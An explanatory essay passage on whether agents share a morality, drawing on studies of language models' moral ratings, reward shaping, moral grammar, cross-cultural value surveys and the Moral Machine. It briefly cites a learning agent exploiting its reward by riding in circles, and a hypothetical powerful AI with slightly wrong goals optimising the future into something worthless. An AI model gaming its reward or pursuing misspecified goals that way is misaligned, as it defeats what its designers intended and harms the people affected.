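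Two agents' ratings can also correlate highly without agreeing. If a model doubled every human rating, turning −1 into −2 and 2 into 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlation was again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

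Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for cases like that of Cara's brother, which separate two ways of judging that had always agreed. They took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion's team had used and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, to greatly alter the meaning. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions, and gave both sets to four models. They told both the people and the models that strange wordings were not mistakes.

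| Original | New version | Average human rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new ones. The average human rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models responded to similar wording, while people responded to meaning.

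That conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini better than Llama or Centaur, which moved about half as far as people did. All four models are far behind those of late 2026, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The study's design matters more here, because it shows how a model can match people almost perfectly on one set of cases and poorly on cases that differ by a word. Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that answers as humans do on every possible input. The proof supports the general worry, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which a given model will fail.

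These studies are also difficult to use as a test of whether a model shares "human" morality because they compare it with an average. Ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.93 on a scale eight points wide, so some people must have approved of it while others strongly condemned it. A model could match the average exactly and agree with hardly anyone. Models' answers also vary much less than people's do. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 and could not analyze six of them, because the model gave nearly the same answer each time to questions on which people differ.

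### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2026 that tests of this kind measure the wrong thing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they start from Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge a speaker has, and performance, how the speaker uses it on particular occasions. Moral performance is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas's team call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. They add that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, which makes it unclear whether it has a single morality to compare with anyone's.

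Researchers have tried to get closer to measuring competence by scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say what reasons they provide, reach a coherent judgment, and notice when it needs more information.

Another test, MoReBench, uses marking schemes written by philosophers, which list the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 68% to 72% when they discussed the dilemmas freely. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair and asked the models to write their own marking schemes for 100 of the cases. The models' schemes covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' content. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are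 much better at moral reasoning than earlier results suggested.

The models seem to know which considerations matter. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama scored only 53.5% when discussing the dilemmas freely. Either small models know nearly as much about morality as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or writing a marking scheme is too easy a task to tell them apart. The marking schemes also don't show whether the considerations a model lists determine its verdicts. Cara, for example, could probably explain well why harm and loyalty matter, and then look up the answer on the company's list.

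## Do agents share a morality if they differ only in how they weigh things?

Cara could match all of Ana's verdicts without deciding the way she does. Ben, by contrast, uses Ana's formula with different weights, so he can keep quiet where she would report. If sharing the formula's structure is enough, Ana and Ben run the same moral computation.

Many people think of moral disagreement as a difference in how people weigh things. A reader of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* suggested that people generally have similar basic values but rank them differently, so people from different cultures disagree about whether to die with honor or live in disgrace. Another reader, commenting on *By Which It May Be Judged*, wrote that everyone weighs things a little differently, but most people weigh the important things about the same.

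Some differences in weight don't change any verdict. If Ana doubled both her weights, from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, her score for the theft would rise from 7 to 14, but her verdict on this and every other theft would stay the same, because only the ratio of the weights matters. Ana reports a friend when the harm is more than half the loyalty she owes, and Ben when it is more than twice the loyalty he owes. With loyalty at 3, her cut-off is 1.5 and his is 6, so they disagree whenever the harm lies between those figures. Exchanging their beliefs about the harm wouldn't end the disagreement, because Ana would still report at 2 and Ben would still keep quiet at 5. But if they only heard about stolen pencils and major fraud, they might never discover that their weights differ.

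### Reward functions that lead to the same choices

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each step the program might take. Researchers have worked out when two reward functions make the same behavior best, which is a general version of the question about Ana's weights.

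Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change that is also harmless, called potential shaping. You give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and then add

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for every step from a state *s* to a state *s*′. The discount factor, γ, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

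Suppose Ana has promised to return a book, and she gives 10 points to delivering it and none to anything else. Her brother has made the same promise, but he gives himself 4 points for setting out and 6 for delivering the book, and subtracts 4 whenever he turns back. (His potential is 4 on the road and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1.) However often he turns back, his total is 10 if he delivers the book and 0 if he ends up at home instead, so the same actions are best for both.

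Without the penalty for turning back, he could collect any number of points by repeatedly setting out and returning home. Ng and his colleagues cite a program that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because it earned rewards for getting closer but lost nothing for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the start. They proved that potential shaping is the only kind of addition to the rewards that is guaranteed to preserve the best behavior in every environment.

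In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked when two reward functions rank all possible plans of action in the same order, rather than only agreeing on the best one. They proved that, in a given environment, this happens only if one function can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping, moving reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward, or a combination of these.

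How an agent divides reward among an action's possible results matters for morality, even when the expected reward stays the same. Suppose one person values a rescue attempt at 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while another values it at 5 either way because they think trying is what counts. When half of all attempts succeed, both value an attempt at 5, so they make the same choices. If better equipment raises the success rate to 90%, the first person values an attempt at 9, while the second still values it at 5. Given an alternative that both value at 7, the first would now attempt the rescue and the second would not.

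So the mathematics can remove differences that don't affect any choice, but some of those differences could affect choices if the world changed. It also treats a morality only as a guide to choice. Ana and her brother would always do the same things, but he thinks a person who sets out has already done something good, and she doesn't. If praise and blame are also outputs of a moral computation, their computations differ.

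### A moral grammar with settings

Noam Chomsky and other linguists proposed in the 1980s that all human languages share a set of principles and differ in a limited number of parameters, which work like switches. One parameter determines whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Children are born with the principles and set the switches by listening to the people around them.

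The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser applied this idea to morality. Mikhail wanted to explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. He suggested that people unconsciously break an act into its goal, means and side effects, much as they break a sentence into phrases, and then apply rules to the result, including a ban on deliberately attacking someone. On this account, pushing the man is an attack used as a means, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

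In *Moral Minds* (2006), Hauser added parameters that each society sets for itself. He thought that every society restricts killing, for example, but that societies differ in whom they protect and which exceptions they allow. On this view, everyone shares one structure and only the settings vary. The claim has the same form as one about weights, though the settings aren't always numerical.

In 2008 the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued against the analogy between morality and grammar. Linguists had argued that children must be born knowing some grammar because they hear too little, and adults correct them too seldom, to work out the rules. Prinz replied that adults constantly tell children which acts are wrong, punish them and explain why, so children could learn moral rules without any built-in ones. He also doubted that the supposedly universal rules have much content. Societies have approved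 of headhunting, gladiatorial combat and cannibalism, and a ban on harm is hardly a shared rule if each society can make whatever exceptions it likes.

Chandra Sripada argued that moral rules vary too widely to come from a fixed set of options. He proposed that people are born with biases that make some rules easier to accept and pass on. An inborn aversion to sex with people one grew up with, for example, would make bans on incest common without making them identical or strictly universal. On this account, people share leanings toward certain rules but may not share a formula in which to weigh things.

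The analogy also poses a problem for the unity claim, even if Mikhail and Hauser are right. English and Japanese speakers may share a universal grammar, but they speak different languages, so by analogy agents could share a moral grammar and still have different moralities.

### Weights drawn from a group

Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built the distinction between structure and weights into a statistical model in *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017). In their model, everyone judges actions by adding up the effects on the people concerned, but individuals differ in how much weight they give to themselves, relatives, members of their group and everyone else. The model is hierarchical, meaning that each person's weights come from a distribution that describes the group. A child who watches a few people make hard choices can estimate their weights and also what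 is normal in the group.

Knowing the group helps a great deal when there is little evidence about a person. Suppose 80% of the staff at Ana's company have her weights and 20% have Ben's, and everyone acts against their own weights one time in ten. A newcomer keeps quiet about a friend's theft that did a harm of 4, as Ben would and Ana wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she has Ben's weights rises from 20% to

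(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

A second silence of the same kind would raise the chance to about 95%. These figures depend on the assumed rate of slips. If people acted against their own weights three times in ten, the first silence would raise the chance to only 37%.

Richard Kim and colleagues used a similar model in 2018 to analyze answers from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everybody. They described each character by a few general features, such as being young or being human, and estimated how much weight each player gave to each feature. Because the model also learned how the weights varied across the group, it could predict a player's later answers from a few earlier ones.

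These models are evidence that a common formula with individual weights usefully summarizes people's choices. They are weaker evidence that people really share the formula, since the researchers assumed it for everyone before fitting the weights. The models would assign weights to a player who always spared the larger number and to one who always followed the law, even if neither player had weighed one consideration against another.

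In the hierarchical models, the spread of a group's weights could measure how far its members share a morality. If the spread is narrow, you can infer nearly everything about a member's morality from the group's distribution, but if it is wide, two members may have little in common apart from the list of features they weigh.

### When everything shares a structure

The weights in these models are numbers attached to a short list of considerations. If anything can count as a weight, any two agents share a structure.

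The reason is that one machine can imitate all the others. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine together with an input, and gives the output that machine would give. Ordinary computers work this way, running whatever program someone loads. We could therefore say that Ana, Cara and a paperclip maximizer all have the structure "run program *p* on the situation" and differ only in the single parameter *p*. For Ana, *p* is her formula. For Cara it is an instruction to consult the company's list, and for the paperclip maximizer an instruction to make paperclips.

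Requiring the parameters to be numbers doesn't solve this, because a number's digits can encode a program. Also requiring that a small change in a parameter make only a small change in behavior would help exclude encoded programs, since changing one digit could produce an unrelated program, while a small change in Ana's weights only shifts her cut-off a little. But it wouldn't exclude artificial neural networks, which usually meet this requirement. Several mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network with a single layer of internal units can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, given enough units and the right weights. Two networks with the same structure could therefore have completely different moralities because their weights differ.

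A better restriction is to limit how much information the parameters can carry. Ana's formula has two weights, and only their ratio affects her verdicts. Saying that she and Ben share a structure is informative if the shared part contains most of what we need to describe either of them. Statisticians use a similar standard, minimum description length, when they choose the theory that gives the shortest combined description of the theory and the data.

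This rules out the universal machine, since all of Ana's morality would be in the parameter. But the length of a description is a poor guide to moral importance. Putting a minus sign in front of Ana's first weight adds only one symbol, but she now treats preventing harm as a reason *against* reporting. Setting the weight to zero removes harm from her morality. If zeros are allowed, we share a structure with a paperclip maximizer, because its weights on everything but paperclips can be zero, as can our weight on paperclips.

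A defender of the criterion should therefore require all agents to give every consideration some weight and to count it in the same direction. This rule is reasonable, but it can treat a tiny difference in weight as a difference in structure. Someone who gives loyalty a weight of 0.0001 passes and someone who gives it none fails, even though the two would make the same choices in all ordinary cases.

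### Wings and feathers

Biology might provide a less arbitrary boundary between structure and weights. Structure could be the mental machinery that all healthy humans develop, and weights could be whatever varies from one person to another. But if structure is defined as what all humans have in common, they share it by definition. The claim that humans share a moral structure is interesting only if the common part is large and explains most of how people make moral judgments.

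Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument suggests that the common part is large. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, he imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in a million has all six, so natural selection has almost no chance to favor the combination. A complex adaptation must therefore develop gene by gene. A new gene that depends on an older one brings little benefit until nearly everybody has the older one. By the time an organ has dozens of cooperating genes, the whole species has some version of it. Yudkowsky makes an exception for sex differences, since neither sex drives the other to extinction.

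The argument goes back to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who published a detailed version in 1990. Its premises are somewhat too strong. Readers pointed out that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, so they are not independent, and that a gene can spread when only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on. Others mentioned frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait is more advantageous when it is rare. Cheats do well among trusting people, but as they multiply they find fewer victims, so a population could settle into a stable mixture of the two. The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that selection maintains psychopathy in this way. If she was right, some psychopaths are not broken versions of the standard human design, contrary to what defenders of unity tend to assume.

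Even if we accept the argument, agents could still differ in how they weigh things. Yudkowsky himself says that all birds have wings but some have slightly smoother feathers. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) shows how much such small variations can matter by summarizing Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending agree that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but argue that simple changes can spread quickly and have powerful effects. In one example, a Russian scientist took only forty years to breed foxes that liked human company, because selection could adjust mechanisms that wild foxes already had instead of creating new ones.

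Cochran and Harpending also suggest that human populations differ psychologically for genetic reasons, which is speculative and much disputed. The point about weights requires only that individuals differ. Twin studies attribute roughly 40% to 50% of the variation in personality traits to genetic differences. Experience and culture can also change how people weigh things. A commenter on Sotala's post, citing the psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt, described human morality as universal in form but local in content, because the shared machinery is built to absorb the morality of the place where a child grows up.

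The evolutionary argument is therefore good evidence that people have much the same equipment for making moral judgments, but poor evidence that they would make the same judgments. A reader of Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that whatever all humans share must be compatible with every moral view that any human holds, so it can't show that any of those views is mistaken.

### How much difference is too much?

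Yudkowsky lets Bob and Sally ignore a difference in the sixth decimal place. He also has Bob say that he would still argue with Sally about right and wrong if they meant the same "up to the third decimal place". In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky says that with a different mathematical education he would find somewhat different proofs elegant, but his feeling would still be about much the same thing.

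The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that this tolerance fits badly with Yudkowsky's fears about AI. Yudkowsky thinks that value is fragile, meaning that two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but disagree about which of a huge range of possibilities is best. For example, a very powerful AI whose goals were nearly right but lacked our dislike of boredom might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one perfect experience, which he considers worthless. Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would be happy with the repeated experience, and if they still endorsed it on reflection, their ideal future would be as empty to Yudkowsky as one full of paperclips.

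Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and separate at the far end. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who only want to minimize suffering agree about most everyday questions. But if they had unlimited power, the first group would create as much bliss as possible, while the second might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

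Small differences in weight are less dangerous than these examples suggest. Suppose you want a future with both happiness and variety, and each is worthless to you without the other. Somebody else divides 100 units of resources between them, and you value the resulting future at √(*xy*), where *x* is the number of units that go to happiness and *y* the number that go to variety.

| Who decides | Happiness | Variety | Value to you |
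|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with your weights | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Someone who weighs them 60 to 40 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| Someone who ignores variety | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate difference in weights loses 2% of the value, while leaving out a consideration loses all of it. Yudkowsky's example of boredom is like the last row. So is Carlsmith's suggestion that utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, because those factions would disagree about what to count, not how much it counts. This somewhat supports a criterion that gives more importance to structure than to weights.

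More generally, suppose your score for an option never differs from mine by more than *d*. If you choose your favorite, I lose at most 2*d* compared with my own favorite, because you score your favorite at least as high as mine and our scores for each differ by at most *d*. This holds however many options you search through. Extreme optimization can produce a disaster only if our scores differ much more in strange situations than in familiar ones.

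Two agents whose weights are close can still reach opposite verdicts if the quantities are large. Imagine a plan with benefits of 1,005,000 and harms of 1,000,000. Someone who weighs benefits and harms equally gives it a score of 5,000, while someone who gives harms 1% more weight gives it −5,000. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* made a similar point in 2008, that a disagreement worth a billionth of a life becomes worth a whole life when a decision affects a billion people.

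Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown that human values are fragile in this way. He says the argument needs a better account of when and why similar values diverge, and he thinks a great many people, given such power, would produce a future much better than paperclips. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives further reasons for optimism. Human brains are very similar, and people's moral views have converged considerably, even though modern life is already extreme by our ancestors' standards. Many preferences are also about a person's own life, so in a large universe people could often satisfy them without interfering with each other.

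Carlsmith adds that people have never relied on having identical values. Laws, checks and balances, and a rough equality of power mean we seldom have to find out what our neighbors would do if they controlled everything. How much difference in weights we can tolerate therefore depends partly on what each person gets to decide. Ana and Ben can work together for years while each decides whether to report their own friends, but they have to settle their difference if the company asks them to write one rule for everybody.

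## Do cultures hold the same values in a different order of priority?

Ana and Ben both care about harm and loyalty but weigh them differently. People often describe disagreements between cultures the same way, saying that cultures hold the same values and differ only in how they rank them. Psychologists have tested this on hundreds of thousands of people and found that, on average, most nations rank the values in much the same order, at least when the values are as abstract as "equality" or "tradition". Nations differ more when researchers ask about particular acts, such as getting divorced or pushing a man off a bridge.

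### Ten values in a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives across many situations and vary in importance. In *Basic Human Values*, he explains that people in all cultures recognize ten kinds of values. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, you can seek excitement and pleasure in a single action, but seldom excitement and security.

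In Schwartz's original survey, people rate 56 or 57 items, such as "equality" and "wealth", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and the score for each of the ten values is the average rating of its items. Each item in a later questionnaire describes a person in a sentence, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and respondents mark how much that person resembles them. Because some people rate everything highly, GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends subtracting each person's average rating before comparing priorities.

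Schwartz and Bardi's *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, where the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Average rank in 13 nations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | choosing one's own thoughts and actions | 2= |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | 8 |
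| Hedonism | pleasure | 7 |
| Achievement | success by social standards | 6 |
| Power | control over people and resources | 10 |
| Security | safety and stability | 4 |
| Conformity | obeying rules and not upsetting others | 5 |
| Tradition | keeping up customs and religion | 9 |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | 1 |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | 2= |

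The circle has a different kind of structure from Ana's formula. Researchers find the circle's structure by checking which values the same people tend to rate highly. It shows that people who prize security usually care less about stimulation, but it doesn't show how anyone combines the two to reach a verdict.

### A ranking that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi also had ratings from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54. Within each of the three sets, they correlated each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations' ratings. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets.

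These correlations are compatible with serious disagreement. A nation could share the teachers' average ranking except for swapping self-direction, ranked second, with conformity, ranked fifth. Most people would call that a very different culture, yet its rank correlation with the average would still be 0.89, slightly above the teacher samples' median of 0.88.

All the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Their mean correlation with the worldwide average was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students, but they correlated with one another at 0.92 and 0.94, which suggests that they share a distinct ranking and that the difference is not just noise. Students in Fiji and the Philippines gave a similar ranking.

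Schwartz and Bardi explain the common ranking by what groups need to function. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, so adults teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who work and solve problems, and they have to let members satisfy some of their own desires. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports much the same ranking as early as ages 7 to 11, among 3,088 children in six countries who answered with the help of pictures.

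If this explanation is right, the ratings may partly reflect which values people have learned to praise. Schwartz and Bardi reply that the ratings are related to how people vote, what jobs they choose and how they treat the environment. In Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves favorably were no more likely than others to rate the approved values highly.

All these figures compare national averages, whereas the unity claim is about individuals. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much people's priorities vary between countries and within them. They used data from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and from representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people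 agree on within countries but that differs between them.

Fischer and Schwartz found that a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variation in ratings of values, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). For example, suppose one country's average rating of a value is one standard deviation above the mean for all countries, and another's is one standard deviation below. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will rate the value higher than a random person from the second about 58% of the time if country explains 2% of the variation, and about 70% of the time if it explains 12%, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

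Nationality is a poor guide to a person's values, because 88% to 98% of the variation lies within countries. Some of that variation is careless answering, but much of it must be real disagreement between people in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz's result is therefore good evidence against the view that each culture has its own morality, but it doesn't show that any two people have the same one. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences (2020)* also objects that averages don't capture how values fit together within a person. If half a country lives for adventure and the other half for safety, the averages will show a moderate liking for both, even though nobody there has that combination of values.

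Even two individuals with the same ranking can reach opposite verdicts. Ana gives harm twice the weight of loyalty, and another person gives it 1.1 times the weight, so both rank harm first. If a friend's theft rates 2 for harm and the loyalty each of them owes the friend rates 3, Ana's score for reporting the friend is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 and the other person's is 1.1 × 2 − 3 = −0.8, so only Ana reports the friend.

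### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

People in two countries may give different answers because they have different values, or because they understand the question differently. Psychologists investigate this by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. In the usual model, a person's answer depends on how strongly she holds the value behind the question:

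answer = intercept + loading × strength of the value + random error.

The loading is how much the answer rises when the value becomes one unit stronger. The intercept is the answer when the value's strength is zero. Here are invented figures for the question about obeying all the laws, which is meant to measure conformity.

| Country | Intercept | Loading | Answer if conformity is 2 | Answer if conformity is 4 |
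|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

People in B answer one point higher than equally conformist people in A, perhaps because admitting to breaking the law is risky there. People in C give lower answers, and their answers vary less with how conformist they are, perhaps because many of them think of the law as something for tax lawyers.

There are three main grades of invariance:

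- Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together into the same values, or factors, in every country.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A and B pass this test, but C doesn't match them. With metric invariance, researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as age.
- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, which A and B don't have. Without it, a difference in average scores may be only a difference in how people respond to the question.

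Subtracting each person's average rating corrects for a habit of giving high ratings to everything, but not for one question that people in one country read differently, so it doesn't solve the problem in B.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reviews invariance tests of Schwartz's values. The European Social Survey measures these values with 21 questions. In its data, researchers could distinguish only seven values, after merging some neighbors on the circle, and these had metric but not scalar invariance. A longer questionnaire divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones, ten of which had scalar invariance across eight countries. All 19 had approximate scalar invariance when Cieciuch and colleagues allowed loadings and intercepts to differ slightly between countries.

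That is encouraging, but six of the eight countries were European and the others were Israel and New Zealand. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the Chinese version of the longer questionnaire consistently measured the 19 values among 9,590 people. Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, in *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, used descriptions of people instead of abstract items and found roughly the expected circle in South Africa and among Ugandan girls of 13 and 14. But in six of Schwartz and Bardi's samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the abstract survey failed to separate several of the values. Schwartz and two colleagues later wrote that the circle fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies", and Strack and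 Dobewall set out to measure how much less well.

Questionnaires specifically about morality have done worse. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, that moral judgment rests on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant such concerns are to their judgments of right and wrong. As *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* notes, Iurino and Saucier found in 2020 that the questionnaire did not hold together well across 27 countries. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that no earlier model of it fitted their data adequately. Their own model, which fitted well, has seven foundations and separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity.

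In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In the first version, two people could both rate fairness as highly relevant, and so appear to agree, even if one thought a bonus should be shared equally and the other thought it should go to those who worked hardest.

Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications on traits, values and beliefs. They found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures, though the 21-question values survey had partial scalar invariance. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences in average scores.

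Some researchers think requiring invariance is too strict. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that a country's average score can be useful without it, as long as the score predicts what it should, such as the country's laws. *Why Measurement Invariance Testing is Important in Comparative Values Research*, a presentation published by the European Values Study, replies that some of the criticisms rest on misconceptions about measurement. Prediction may be enough for a political scientist, but the unity claim depends on whether people in different countries mean the same thing by their answers. An average could predict a country's laws well even if its people understood the questions differently from people elsewhere.

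A failed test doesn't show that two cultures have different moralities, since a misleading question can hide real agreement as easily as it can create false agreement. Some failures matter more than others. If intercepts differ, people may only be using the scale differently. If answers to questions about purity cluster together in one country but not in another, people in the two countries may not be weighing the same considerations.

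### One value, different acts

Hanel and colleagues looked at whether people in different countries associate different acts, which they call instantiations, with the same value. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting garbage in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. But few differences were this large. Answers varied so much within each country that almost no example was mentioned by even half of the participants there.

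In a second study, Brazilian and British students read 138 examples and chose the value each one promoted. Both groups clearly chose the intended value for 86 of them, so people can usually recognize an example that would not have occurred to them. One of the few striking exceptions was "living your own life and not following the crowd", for which 83% of the British students chose freedom, compared with 1% of the Brazilians. 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which Schwartz's theory places on the other side of the circle.

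Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Turks value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support equality between men and women less. In most other European countries, people who cared more about equality in the abstract also cared more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. Someone who compared only the ratings of "equality" would conclude that Turks and other Europeans agree.

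The same thing can happen in Ana's office. Suppose her colleague Dev uses her formula and her weights, but thinks he owes loyalty to the company and none to a friend who steals from it. Ana enters 1 for the harm of a friend's theft and 3 for the loyalty she owes the friend, so her score is −1 and she keeps quiet. Dev also enters 1 for harm but 0 for loyalty, so his score is 2 and he reports his friend. Because they use the same weights, the two would rate loyalty and harm identically in a survey.

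Anthropologists' records raise a similar difficulty. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages that showed whether people thought such behavior was good or bad, and in 961 people thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly, because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search records of 256 societies for words related to the seven behaviors, and found them in most.

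This agreement is impressive, and it rules out the idea that a society might treat helping one's family as wicked. But the categories are broad. Raiding the next village and pulling a child out of a fire can both count as bravery, and "helping one's group" doesn't specify who belongs to the group. Curry and his colleagues also didn't try to measure which of the seven takes priority when they conflict, as bravery and respect for property did in Chuuk.

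Cultures hold the same values with different priorities only in a limited sense. People nearly everywhere recognize a common list of goals and can usually tell which acts serve them. This shows that they share a structure only if the words on the list stand for the same considerations for everyone. The broader a word is, the easier it is to agree that it matters. For example, everybody would presumably rate "doing the right thing" as very important, even if they disagreed about what is right.

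### What people choose in particular cases

Researchers can avoid relying on the labels by presenting people with a situation and recording their verdicts. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each accident, the car had to kill one of two groups, which differed in nine respects, including number, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally.

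The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of survival was 0.49 higher for younger characters than for older ones, so players spared the young about three times out of four. Almost half a million players also gave details about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference. Men, for instance, also preferred to save women, though less strongly than women did.

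Awad and colleagues then compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. The Southern countries were also less inclined to save humans over pets, and more inclined to save women and people who looked fit. Only the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were equally strong in all three clusters. Countries that resembled the United States in the World Values Survey tended to resemble it in the game. The correlation between a country's distance from the United States in the survey and its distance in the game was 0.49.

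That pattern looks like one structure with different weights, but averages can't establish this. If players spare the young three times out of four, perhaps everyone favors the young but sometimes lets another factor decide. Or perhaps three quarters of them always favor the young and the rest always favor the old, so the two groups weigh age in opposite directions.

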